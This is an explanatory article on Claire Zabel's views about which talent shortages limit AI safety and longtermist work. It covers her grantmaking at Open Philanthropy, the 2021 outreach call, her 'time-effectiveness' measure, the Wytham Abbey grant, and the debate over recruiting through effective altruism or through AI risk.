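# Claire Zabel's views on which AI safety talent bottlenecks matter most

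## Zabel's role and the search for capable recruits up to 2021

Claire Zabel is a managing director at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. For much of her career there, Zabel's job was to get more capable people working on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That job requires a view on what the field lacks, since funding more researchers, for example, achieves little if nobody can manage them. Zabel has set out parts of her view publicly since 2017, in a talk, some forum posts and a few hiring notices.

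### Career, and whose words are whose

Zabel studied Earth systems at Stanford, where she also researched solar geoengineering. She then became a research analyst at GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. From there she moved to Open Philanthropy, which had begun within GiveWell as "GiveWell Labs", according to an editor's note to Karnofsky's *Incoming Program Officer* (2015). In an earlier staff biography, Open Philanthropy says she joined in August 2015.

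Sources differ slightly on when Zabel began her next job, running Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team. The funder's staff page, *Claire Zabel*, lists her as running it from 2018 to 2024. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), Zabel wrote that she took over the area in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had worked on it part-time. When she stepped down in early 2024, chief executive Alexander Berger credited her in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* (2024) with more than five years in charge, which could fit either start date. She also oversaw the funder's biosecurity team for two stretches, and she now leads a team that prepares for the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon.

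The capacity-building team has had several names, which in 2021 and 2022 referred to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Other teams at Open Philanthropy paid for direct work on AI or pandemics. Open Philanthropy described Zabel's team as working "at one level of indirection" because it tried to bring people and attention to those problems. The team had only four members in March 2022, though its yearly commitments had grown from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021.

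Little of the record comes from Zabel alone. She gave the 2017 talk and wrote the March 2022 update, which she described as mostly her own perspective. She and a colleague, Asya Bergal, co-signed the 2021 call for proposals, and said that one of its footnotes gave only the views of "the team running this particular program, not Open Philanthropy as a whole". Another colleague, Eli Rose, reported on the survey and the grants that followed. The biographies and Berger's announcement come from her employer. Rose and Berger are good sources on what the team did, but weaker ones on what Zabel thought.

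### What a talent bottleneck is

A talent bottleneck is a shortage of suitable people that limits how much useful work gets done, even when money is available. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours defined a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. You can estimate the gap by asking people in charge of the work how much money they would give up for a good hire. 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors what yearly sum an outstanding colleague was worth to them. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions.

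Raising salaries can't quickly fix a shortage of people whose skills take years to acquire. In 2015, 80,000 Hours gave AI safety as one example of this problem. Elon Musk had just donated $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the good proposals still without funding. Other rich donors were interested but thought there were too few researchers to fund.

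In April 2019 80,000 Hours said that its talk of "talent constraints" in general had confused people, and that it was more useful to name the particular skill that a particular problem lacks. This matters for AI safety because its shortages differ. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what organisations have published about hiring, reports that research fellowships, which train newcomers for a few months under a mentor, expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and that many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Young technical researchers are therefore plentiful, but senior ones who can guide them are scarce. MATS Research, which runs one of the more prestigious fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, so organisations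 with money to spend turn promising beginners away.

Research managers are even harder to find, according to the overview, although a good one need not be a great researcher. Policy organisations seem to want people who combine technical and political knowledge, but the public evidence on this is thin and partly out of date. Generalists can run varied projects or organisations without being specialist researchers. A vacancy for one may draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide find, investigate and recommend AI safety grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The overview also reports a suspicion that founders are scarce, but gives no solid data.

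Each of these shortages needs its own remedy. A summer camp for gifted teenagers, for example, won't help a laboratory that needs a research manager this year. A funder that misjudges the shortage therefore pays for the wrong remedy. In AI safety, one funder's judgement is especially important because Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the philanthropic money, according to a guess in the same overview. Someone whose project addresses a shortage that Coefficient Giving doesn't recognise has few other places to apply.

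### Which people a young field needs: biosecurity in 2017

Zabel's earliest public statement on this subject is about biosecurity. In a talk to an effective altruist audience, Zabel (2017) described a field that had long lacked funding. This had caused a shortage of people, as many had left the field and young people were struggling to get in. She called the situation "pretty dire".

More money would not have fully solved the problem, though, because most of the people who remained worked on smaller outbreaks, while Open Philanthropy cared about pandemics that might kill hundreds of millions. Zabel said that specialists had until recently treated discussion of more than a million deaths as somewhat taboo, and that they also had a practical reason to focus on smaller outbreaks, which were more common and made their work look relevant to the few funders there were. She wanted researchers who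 "care about the same risks we care about". In her later writing she calls such people "aligned", a use of the word unrelated to the alignment of AI systems.

When an audience member asked whether the funder wanted high-level strategists or laboratory scientists, Zabel said the field sorely needed both. She thought specialists in policy or biomedical science might be more useful in the long term, since she hoped the strategic questions would be answered within a few years. Her enthusiasm for a junior researcher would depend on the person's goals, value alignment, dedication and particular talents. She did not think a relevant degree was essential at the start. Much of the work was gathering and analysing information, and she thought a newcomer with no special background could become productive fairly quickly. She did want people who could accept doing a lot of work without sharing it widely,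 because some findings would help an attacker.

Open Philanthropy made a grant in line with this the next year. Its *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018), which Zabel investigated, provided about $570,000 over three years for five people at the start of their careers to work and study in the area. Her team later funded early-career people across longtermist causes through Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2021), a grant of about $1.77 million that Bastian Stern investigated.

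### The July 2021 call for outreach projects

By the summer of 2021, money looked plentiful. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), 80,000 Hours put the funds committed to effective altruist causes at about $46 billion, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015, and the number of active members at about 7,400. It illustrated the imbalance with what it admitted was rough arithmetic, assuming that donors want to employ 30% of members at $100,000 a year each and can spend 2% of their funds every year indefinitely. In 2015, $10 billion would yield $200 million a year and employing 30% of 2,500 people would cost $75 million, leaving $125 million unspent. In 2021, $50 billion would yield $1 billion and employing 30% of 7,500 people would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million. 80,000 Hours concluded that the movement most lacked people who could think up, run or vet large projects. It valued one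 such person above a donor giving $3 million a year, and often above one giving $10 million.

About $16.5 billion of the total belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Without that money, about $30 billion remains, and the same calculation gives a surplus of $375 million, half as large but still three times the 2015 surplus. On those figures, funding had grown only about as fast as membership. The claim that funding was growing faster than the number of people therefore depended heavily on the FTX money, unlike the claim that there was more funding than the available people could absorb.

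The call for proposals, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (2021), appeared in the same month. In it, Bergal and Zabel offered to fund projects that would draw "highly capable people" into work on the long-term future, and explained in a footnote that they wanted to enlarge the pool of talent for that work. They wanted above all to reach people aged 15 to 25 who were unusually gifted in science and mathematics, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking or debate. AI alignment research was one of several paths they hoped these recruits would take, along with reducing the risks from synthetic biology, holding senior national security posts, and writing and speaking about the ideas.

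They invited proposals for camps, fellowships, scholarships, seminars and retreats. Their made-up examples, meant as inspiration and not as instructions, included a free two-week summer school in Oxford for high-school students, a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates, and a week in Berkeley combined with a $20,000 merit scholarship. They also invited proposals to spread written and recorded material through podcasts, video channels, online courses, magazines and books. Budgets could run to millions of dollars a year, and someone with only a rough idea could ask for three months' pay to develop it. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy would spend in total, Bergal replied that there was no set maximum and that the team expected to be limited by a shortage of promising applications, "not the cost".

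Their main evidence for starting young was a survey Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. Zabel managed the project and Rose wrote up the results. The 217 respondents, most of them in or close to longtermist work, had first met effective altruist or related ideas at an average age of 20, and thought on average that 16 would have been best for them. University groups accounted for 65% to 75% of the impact that respondents credited to local and student EA groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40% to 55%.

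This is suggestive but weak evidence about whom outreach would win over. The team had invited people whom it or its advisers already thought promising, so nearly everyone in the sample was a success story, as Rose acknowledged. The sample didn't include people who had met the same ideas at 16 and disliked them. The preferred age of 16 also rests on respondents' guesses about how their lives would have gone if they had met the ideas at a different age.

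Bergal and Zabel wanted both quality and quantity. They favoured programmes that could grow to reach hundreds or even tens of thousands of people a year, but also wanted selection by Olympiad results, test scores and competitive awards. These aims are compatible if outstanding recruits are rare and scattered, because finding them then takes a wide search. They advised founders without a track record to start with a small pilot and get the quality right before expanding, and warned that a large scholarship would attract people who only wanted the money. Adam Steinberg, a commenter, objected that all this was aimed at elite students, although charities need staff at many levels and people in ordinary occupations could use the ideas too. The call does not address this point, and a funder looking for future alignment researchers might not think it needs to. Another drawback of recruiting at 15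 is delay. A 15-year-old who attended a camp in 2021 would be 20 in 2026, and the shortages that employers now describe are mostly of experienced people.

Thirteen months later, Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, reported 93 applications and more than $5 million granted. A more detailed breakdown in the same post counts 94 applications, about 24 of which had nothing to do with effective altruism or longtermism. Of the other 70, the team funded 25, rejected 28 and passed 15 on to two smaller funds; one was still under review and one applicant had apparently withdrawn. The funded projects included an essay contest on existential risk, a summer programme for young debaters, a new magazine called *Asterisk*, and translations into Portuguese and Japanese. Rose wrote that the number and quality of applications, not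 funding, limited the programme and would continue to do so for the foreseeable future.

Bergal's forecast had been right. Bergal and Zabel had set out to find future researchers and officials, but they first ran short of adults able to design and run a summer school, who were not the people the call had described. The severity of that shortage is harder to judge. The team accepted more than a third of the relevant applications, so it did receive good proposals, and whether there are "too few good applications" depends partly on how high a funder sets its standards.

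## 2022: people's time judged scarcer than money

Zabel's own team was short of people too. In February, Zabel and Rose (2022) advertised four kinds of job in *Open Phil's longtermist EA movement-building team is hiring*. Like 80,000 Hours the year before, they saw a "funding overhang", with money in surplus while important projects struggled to find suitable people. They estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide were significantly engaged with effective altruism and thought the number should be far larger. They also wanted to move quickly, because growing the field a few years late would make a big difference if transformative technology might arrive soon.

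Two weeks later Claire Zabel published the update on her team's work, her fullest public account up to then of what the field lacked.

### Why more money did not mean more work

Zabel wrote that, in her experience, most direct longtermist projects were held back by a "dearth of aligned people who are good fits". There was also a lot of money to give away and too few grantmakers to direct it. Her team had more promising ideas for grants than it had time to carry out.

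Neither an excellent manager who doesn't care about existential risk nor a devoted student who can't yet run a project would relieve the shortage. Zabel gave no count of vacancies or failed hiring searches, so the claim rests on her experience as a funder who dealt with many of these projects.

Zabel reported that by 10 March 2022 the team had already committed over $65 million for that year, compared with $60 million for all of 2021 and $26 million for 2020. A few unusually large grants had raised the 2022 figure, and a small part of the money was for regranting programmes, where other people still had to choose the final recipients. She thought the team could double its giving several more times if it hired more strong grantmakers.

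Zabel warned readers not to measure success by these totals. Even among grants good enough to fund, she thought the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. A team could therefore do more good by finding a few excellent projects than by doubling its spending on mediocre ones.

This changed how Zabel thought grantmakers should spend their time. A funder's "bar" is the least good per dollar it will accept from a grant. In her early years in the job, she mostly assessed whether proposals cleared it. By 2022 she knew the main grantees well, and thought she learned much less from evaluating one for the fifth time than for the first. The team's research suggested that its past grants were bringing in promising people at a good rate. Meanwhile, the growth in funding had lowered the bar, so most familiar proposals would clear it easily and further scrutiny would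 rarely change a decision. The closest decisions took the most time, although by definition the choice made little difference. She wanted to spend that time creating new programmes that people could apply to.

### From results per dollar to results per hour

Zabel began to judge these programmes by how much good work each hour of scarce labour would produce, rather than each dollar as before. She called this measure "time-effectiveness". It counted the hours of committed longtermists, whether they worked for the funder or for a grantee.

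For example, she compared career advice with scholarships. Open Philanthropy paid for full-time advisers at 80,000 Hours and also ran scholarships, which made such careers easier to afford and more attractive. When a reader, Ben Pace, found the comparison hard to follow, Zabel explained it in the comments under *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*. For each person who changes career, advice takes a moderate amount of money, a little of the funder's time and a lot of the advisers' time. A scholarship takes a lot of money and a moderate amount of the funder's time, but no adviser time. She thought scholarships took more money per career change but less time overall.

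Pace concluded that scholarships would fail a cost-effectiveness test but pass a time-effectiveness test. Zabel disagreed, saying that scholarships cleared the funding bar on cost-effectiveness alone. They were less cost-effective on average than advising, but 80,000 Hours could use only a limited amount of money for advising. The new time-effectiveness measure affected what her team worked on more than what it was willing to fund. She thought it might matter more to a generalist choosing a project. Mentoring a few promising people on a low salary might achieve more per dollar, but setting up a large advertising campaign for a good piece of writing might achieve more per hour of the generalist's time. In March 2022 she thought the campaign might be the better choice.

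Zabel wrote that she would ideally have a trusted rate for converting hours into dollars, but she didn't have one. In an invented example, an advice programme and a scholarship programme each lead 20 equally good people to change career. The advice programme costs $0.5 million and takes 4,000 hours of scarce labour, while the scholarships cost $2 million and take 500 hours. Advice is four times as cost-effective but scholarships are eight times as time-effective, so which is better depends on the rate. The dollar figures already include salaries, so the value of an hour here is what the person's other work would have been worth beyond their pay.

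| Invented programme | Money | Scarce hours | Full cost if an hour is worth $200 | Full cost at $430 | Full cost at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $0.5 million | 4,000 | $1.3 million | $2.2 million | $4.5 million |
| Scholarships | $2 million | 500 | $2.1 million | $2.2 million | $2.5 million |

The scholarships cost $1.5 million more and save 3,500 hours, so they are the better choice if the value of an hour exceeds the pay for it by more than about $430. 80,000 Hours had treated $3 million a year as a minimum value for someone able to run large projects, which is $1,500 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. The scholarships are clearly better if they save the time of people like that, but may well be worse if they save the time of a junior adviser who would otherwise do something less useful.

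The example also assumes that both programmes produce equally good people, which is hard to check. A scholarship can bring in someone who has hardly spoken to anyone in the field and then needs hours of guidance that don't appear in the programme's accounts. Zabel expected the most important projects to use a lot of scarce labour anyway. She also worried that newcomers were already too shy about asking for help, and a rule about saving experienced people's time could make them shyer.

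### Many applicants, few suitable hires

Many people who had looked for these jobs would have been surprised to hear of a shortage. One pseudonymous applicant wrote in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that they had made 20 applications in 12 months without getting an offer. Zabel thought that by 2022 it had become substantially easier to get a job at an effective altruist organisation, and that employers were competing for the most promising candidates, but she added that there were still many more applicants than jobs.

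Both can be true, because applicants aren't interchangeable. If ten organisations each want a research manager, and the same 300 people apply to all of them but only five could do the job, all ten will compete for those five. At least five posts will stay empty, and the other 295 applicants will be rejected everywhere. More applicants will help only if some of them can do the job. The competition continued even though, as Zabel noted, many of the jobs now offered meaningfully higher salaries and better benefits. She thought the situation was probably healthier for job-seekers, but possibly a sign that the number of projects was growing faster than the number of people who wanted to join them.

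Employers may also have created part of the shortage themselves by being too choosy. Zabel's account of her own mistakes gives this some support. She wrote that she should have hired more people, sooner, with less certainty that each would work out and more willingness to part ways if they didn't. She thought her team had been much more cautious about hiring than the average effective altruist organisation, which she already considered cautious. Chief executive Alexander Berger later reached a similar conclusion about all of the funder's work on catastrophic risks. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that grantmaking in that area grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the programme staff only doubled. This left each staff member responsible for over three times as much money, and the funder did not have enough people to take up all the new opportunities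 in AI. The same shortage appears in the team's 2026 hiring notices.

Zabel told inexperienced founders to be more careful about hiring, since many of them gave a new recruit a hard research question and assumed it would get answered because it was now somebody's job. She thought bolder hiring made most sense when a staff shortage was holding up something important, the work was well defined, teachable and easy to judge, and the manager was experienced and willing to fire people. AI alignment research meets few of these conditions, so looser hiring would probably help a laboratory short of senior researchers less than one short of office staff. Grantmaking is also hard to judge, because a grant may take years to show results, but Zabel still thought her team had been too cautious about hiring.

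### Exceptional people or large numbers

The 2021 call for proposals had asked for both quality and quantity. In the March update Zabel leaned slightly towards quality. She worried about "measurability bias", a pull towards grants with impressive figures or credentials, such as those that fund very large numbers of people, sponsor very popular content or involve famous names. Such grants are easy to report and bring social rewards. She wrote that her team, at its most reflective, tended to favour helping exceptionally promising people get more involved and answer the questions their decisions depended on.

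She also worried about "a glut of newer EAs" who would adopt the movement's beliefs without being able to evaluate, criticise or develop them. She thought there were many projects for sharing ideas with newcomers and far fewer for teaching them to reason well, for example by estimating the expected value of a choice, working with probabilities or noticing when they believed something because they wanted to. She could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more on several kinds of project, including teaching these skills, recruiting specifically for AI safety, translation, and advertising good existing material. She was therefore not against reaching large numbers of people.

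The preference for exceptional people is hard to combine with time-effectiveness. An advertising campaign can reach a hundred thousand readers with little expert labour, but helping one gifted person decide whether to work on AI alignment can take an experienced researcher many hours. Saving time is therefore a reason to choose large programmes, which measurability bias also favours. Zabel said that large programmes could be very valuable too, and gave no rule for choosing between them and individual help.

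She did think some direct work recruited people as well as any recruitment programme could. A new research idea can give others several smaller questions to work on, and a new organisation creates jobs for people who could contribute but couldn't found one. Good work also shows outsiders that progress is possible. She thought many community-builders underestimated how much they needed to understand the problems themselves, because a clumsy explanation of AI risk can put off the person it was meant to attract. Asked later that month about programmes to train more recruiters, she was unsure whether the movement was already putting too much effort into recruitment.

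In a comment on the update, a reader named Miranda Zhang raised a different concern, that grantmakers would come to rely on familiar names and reputations because that is easier than finding out whether an unknown applicant shares the funder's goals. Zabel agreed that this needed watching closely, and had already written that with a larger team she would have to rely more on trust and metrics and less on her own view of each project. A focus on time-effectiveness probably makes the problem worse, because reputation is the quickest evidence available to a busy grantmaker, and an exceptional person from outside the usual circles doesn't have one yet.

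### The end of the funding surplus

The surplus ended eight months after the update. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, though they had recovered about half of the loss by early 2024. FTX also collapsed, along with its charitable arm, the Future Fund. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, and that losing it more than halved the money expected for work on catastrophic risks.

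Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out a higher bar for funding. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains that staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and the funder then decided how far down the list it could afford to go. About 40% of the money would have qualified outright and another 30% under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single guess for the share that would have qualified was 55%. These figures cover AI and biosecurity as well as Zabel's programme, and Karnofsky stressed that the grants below the new bar were not necessarily bad.

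Zabel's claim that projects lacked suitable people could stay true after the surplus ended, because losing a donor does not create research managers. But her advice to spend money to save time depended on the surplus, which affected how many dollars an hour was worth. Berger assumed that when expected funding halves, each remaining dollar does about twice as much good. In the invented example, an hour worth $800 before the collapse would then be worth about $400, and the advice programme would beat the scholarships. The new rules still took staff time into account, since one condition for funding a borderline grant was that investigating it would not take a huge amount of time.

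Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours came to think that the phrase "funding overhang" had probably been a mistake. In a note added to 80,000 Hours' October 2021 talk *The growth of effective altruism*, he explained that plentiful funding had not made it easy to raise money. A donor with billions to give may still turn down most applicants.

### Wytham Abbey

Zabel's best-known grant from the years when funding was plentiful was a practical test of the case for saving time. Open Philanthropy gave the Effective Ventures Foundation £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford, as a venue for conferences and workshops. Zabel investigated the grant, and Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, four months before her update.

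In a forum comment written after the funds had shrunk, Zabel wrote that her team had been looking for more ways to spend money to draw people into the field. Because it had so few grantmakers, it was experimenting with approving ready-to-go projects by default. Her team supported dozens of events a year, and organisers spent time finding venues for them. Good venues filled up far in advance, some venues turned out to have faults once an event had begun, and organisers had to learn the layout of each new building and find new suppliers. Busy professionals were harder to attract to cheaper venues further away. Renting near the movement's main centres often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event, so 20 events a year would cost between $600,000 and $2 million. Because the house could be resold, she modelled the money at stake as only a few million dollars.

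Her evidence that events mattered came largely from a survey of about 200 people, apparently the one from late 2020. Many respondents said events had strongly influenced them, especially events where newcomers met experienced people who worked full-time in the area. The respondents were mostly success stories, so the survey could not show how many people attend a workshop and then carry on as before. Evidence that events work also doesn't settle whether to buy a building for them.

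The team had doubts at the time. The man behind the purchase didn't want to be the main person overseeing the house and its events over the next few years, and renovation might take more time and money than he forecast. Zabel also wondered whether the process was moving too fast and whether the house would host enough suitable events. The house was supposed to save organisers' time, but running it required capable people, and the field lacked them.

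Zabel also sat on the board of the charity that received the money. She said that large funders commonly place staff on such boards, that both organisations knew of her two roles, and that the board post was unpaid. Having a colleague investigate the grant would have avoided the overlap but taken more of the four-person team's time.

By the time of the comment, Zabel did not know whether her team would make the grant again. She would have wanted more detailed cost estimates and firmer plans for using the house, but she could still imagine funding something similar. She regretted that the discussions had considered how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy but paid too little attention to everyone else associated with it. Berger, who was co-chief executive when Open Philanthropy made the grant, later said it was a mistake not to have objected, because the "effective altruist castle"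 had harmed the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it.

Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's later evaluation, found that the house's running costs clearly exceeded what its past events were worth to the funder under the new bar. He wrote that the house would have comfortably passed the 2021 bar, which was in force when Zabel approved the purchase. Her decision therefore depended heavily on money staying plentiful. Daniel ranked public relations among the ten most important considerations, but not among the top three.

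Zabel's financial estimate was less accurate. She had thought it unlikely that most of the investment would be lost, but Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported a sale price of about a third of what Open Philanthropy had given. Some of the £11 million difference paid for renovation and running costs, but the total still looks well above the few million dollars in her model.

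## 2022 to 2025: whether to recruit through effective altruism or through AI risk

In March 2022 Zabel wrote that longtermist projects lacked suitable people who shared their goals. By July she suspected that the field's recruiting methods were part of the problem. She explained why in a memo for retreat attendees, *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), which she published with light edits in June 2023. She argued that recruiters were losing good people by leading with effective altruism and longtermism. She offered this as her own hypothesis, not as Open Philanthropy's position, and added in 2023 that she held most of the conclusions more strongly than before.

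Zabel wrote the memo for effective altruists who already put existential risk first. She wanted their recruiting to include more about existential risk, transformative technology and the idea that this may be the most important century in history. She had noticed them using "EAs" or "longtermists" as the main label for anyone who shared their goals, and thought this was becoming awkward. Someone can want to prevent an AI catastrophe without being either. If many capable people are like that, recruiters have underestimated how many people share their goals.

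### The argument of the memo

Most of Zabel's colleagues had first taken up effective altruism, then met arguments about the far future, and then settled on existential risk. She thought this route had worked well for a lot of people, but that others found it too utilitarian or too philosophical, or didn't share the movement's tastes. The word "longtermism" also suggests sustainability and distant concerns, which is misleading if you fear a disaster soon. The people she hoped to gain would not reject these ideas outright, but they might agree politely and then do something that excited them more.

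Her main argument was a reversal test, which asks whether people would choose their present arrangement if they were starting again. She imagined her colleagues waking up in 2022 without their memories and learning that existential risks might be close. She doubted that they would recruit others by first teaching them effective altruism and a philosophy of the far future, since each extra belief is another point at which a listener can drop out. It would be simpler to argue that the risks are large and near, because anyone who accepts that they and their families might die has an ordinary reason to act.

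The test is a good way to spot what people do out of habit, but it leaves out the value of what already exists. By 2022 effective altruism had student groups, conferences and experienced members, and these can be worth using even if nobody would design them from scratch now.

Zabel did not think the old approach had been foolish. When existential risks seemed remote, a person usually needed some unusual philosophical views to make them a priority. She listed several changes since then:

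- AI had improved quickly and visibly. In 2023 she added that this was much truer than when she first wrote it, and that it now seemed a stronger consideration than all the others.
- More people with good credentials had made the case for worrying about AI alignment, and had made it better.
- COVID-19 had made human-caused pandemics easier to take seriously, and respected institutions had handled it worse than many people expected.
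- Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and the war in Ukraine had perhaps accustomed people to sudden, large changes.

She also suspected that her readers overrated the existing approach because they were used to it, it had worked on them, and they tended to assume that other minds were like their own. It also brought in people they enjoyed being around. Many had friends and employees who were attached to effective altruism, so moving away from it was socially difficult. Some had gained status in the movement through a talent for philosophy, which might count for less elsewhere. "We need to win on these problems", she wrote, and not just spend time with the people they got on with best.

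Zabel proposed a "medium-sized reallocation" away from recruiting through effective altruism, to be tried for a few years. The money and effort would go to courses, videos, books, events, groups and one-to-one conversations about existential risk or AI safety. She was unsure about building rivals, such as an "Existential Risk Forum", to institutions that work best when everyone uses the same one.

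She explicitly did not call for an end to all recruiting through effective altruism, and wanted to keep that route strong. She also found the terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism" useful for the things they actually describe, and did not want people to drop them. She acknowledged that reducing existential risk could plausibly diverge from the goals of effective altruism. For example, the welfare of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing misaligned AI, and the two aims might conflict. A recruit who cared only about existential risk would then be less helpful to effective altruists than one who shared their values. She thought this possibility deserved attention but did not outweigh her other arguments.

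### Evidence and objections

The most awkward evidence came from Zabel herself, who knew of relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or biology who had been drawn in by the risk message alone. In 2023 she added that this had seemed truer in 2022. She said the share who had come through effective altruism was surprisingly large, even if most recruiting had gone through it. The evidence on both sides is impressionistic, since she didn't count the people who had come in by either route or those whom effective altruism had put off.

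Nick Laing, commenting under the memo, thought the risk message had brought in so few people because lasting movements rest on a deep philosophy. He expected warnings about extinction to win nods and "instagram likes", but few people to devote their lives to the cause. The memo answers this only indirectly, by noting that people with no interest in effective altruism already produce much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare. So commitment can come from elsewhere, though those causes have sources of motivation that AI risk may lack. Another commenter, Vanessa, was at least one counterexample, as an AI safety researcher who had made AI risk a life's mission without being a longtermist.

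The disagreement is about what share of listeners each message attracts and what share of those go on to change career. In an invented example, 1,000 gifted students hear about effective altruism, 100 are attracted and one in five of those changes career, which gives 20 recruits. Another 1,000 hear only about AI risk, and 300 are attracted, but just one in 20 of those changes career, which gives 15. Laing would then be right about commitment, and the risk message would be the worse choice for a recruiter who could use only one. Zabel could still be right to want both if most of the 15 are people whom effective altruism would have missed. Laing himself suggested trying it, with a group that did not draw its members from effective altruism.

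Jelle Donders worried about what would happen when priorities change. An effective altruist will take existential risk seriously for as long as it looks like the best thing to work on, but "you can't flip this", because someone who has only ever accepted the one cause has no reason to leave it for a better one. Donders also feared that a movement built on the risk alone would become more dogmatic. Zabel had worried in March 2022 about newcomers who adopt conclusions they can't evaluate, and a shorter argument gives them less to evaluate. In the memo, she argued that existential risk was unlikely to stop looking like a plausible top priority. This addresses the danger of the whole cause becoming obsolete, but is less of an answer to smaller shifts within AI work, which her own example of digital minds illustrates.

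David Nash thought the memo did not go far enough, because more people cared about particular fields, such as AI safety or biosecurity, than about existential risk in general, especially among senior professionals. Zabel had already agreed that some recruiting should be specific to a field, but thought a broader label helped to introduce background ideas such as transformative technology. She did not discuss seniority, although AI safety employers are mostly short of experienced people. Someone who has spent 20 years in computer security may need a clear account of the security problem at an AI company more than a theory of existential risk.

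A commenter called Arepo raised an objection that the memo does not answer. Zabel's suggested message was that "you and your loved ones might literally die". The risk of dying is just as good a reason to fear a disaster that kills 90% of people, which would be a global catastrophe but might not be an existential one. Arepo doubted that the people making the appeal cared much about nuclear war, climate change or the less lethal pandemics, and thought it misleading to recruit people with that message and then work on a much narrower set of problems. Zabel mentioned the difference between existential and catastrophic risks as something worth teaching, but did not apply it to her own message.

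People on both sides raised concerns about honesty. Zabel found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while expecting them to end up working on something more specific. JBentham, another commenter, found it equally dicey for recruiters to persuade people with reasons that they did not find the most compelling themselves. Recruiters could address both concerns by telling people early on which problems they work on and why.

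### A new name for the team

Between the writing of the memo and its publication, FTX collapsed and AI risk became a mainstream subject. In March 2023 Berger invited Zabel, the philosopher William MacAskill and several others to discuss whether the movement should recruit more through particular causes. Bastian Stern, who staffed the group, reported the results of an anonymous survey of its members in *Update on cause area focus working group* (2023). On the survey's scale, 5 meant keeping the current balance and 10 meant moving all outreach to particular causes. Answers generally ranged from 6 to 8, with one person choosing 3. Several members feared shifting too far and losing methods with a good record. Six of the eight agreed that much effective altruist outreach understated, to a problematic degree, how much concern about existential risk motivated it.

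The survey was anonymous, so readers cannot identify Zabel's answers. Stern reported that Zabel's team expected to spend proportionally more on recruiting for particular longtermist causes and less on effective altruism, and that this shift had begun before the group met. The team still planned to spend a meaningful amount on effective altruism.

By late September, the team had been renamed Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. A footnote in a hiring notice (Open Philanthropy, 2023) gave its previous name as Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). The wider division had also dropped "Longtermism" from its name. In *AMA*, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) answered questions from the public about the change. Ajeya Cotra, who led the funder's technical AI safety work, said that nobody needs a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology. She said the name reflected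 how the teams already operated and did not imply any specific change of strategy. Her colleague Luke Muehlhauser added that this part of the organisation had originally been called "global catastrophic risks".

Tom Barnes, who had asked Cotra about the name, was not persuaded. In November, Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, described a general move from longtermism to catastrophic risks, citing the renamed team and Zabel's memo among his examples. He guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of it. He accepted that the move would probably bring in more people and money, but thought it blurred a distinction important to longtermists, who consider a disaster that kills 99% of people far less bad than one that kills everyone, provided the survivors recover. He also thought it left out work to make a surviving civilisation better.

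Barnes's other concern was similar to Donders's. He suspected that if longtermism is false, an impartial altruist should probably help people or animals alive today instead of working on AI risk. He worried that people who had never learned to compare causes would not make the switch.

Zabel replied two days later. She agreed with some of these drawbacks and thought they deserved a lot of weight, but wrote that "this isn't mostly a PR thing for me". She pointed out that she had drafted and shared the memo in the summer of 2022. FTX collapsed months later, so the scandal can't have been her original reason, although it could have influenced her decision to publish. She said that people doing outreach had often been trying to interest others in AI risk all along, and had used less accurate words out of habit. She had also come to expect transformative AI sooner, which had substantially increased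 her preference for "GCR" (global catastrophic risk) over "longtermism". Her reply partly answers Arepo's complaint about terminology, but not the complaint about which catastrophes the field works on.

The memo had some influence outside Open Philanthropy. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, told Barnes that his organisation had renamed one of its cause areas largely because the arguments in several posts, including Zabel's, had persuaded it.

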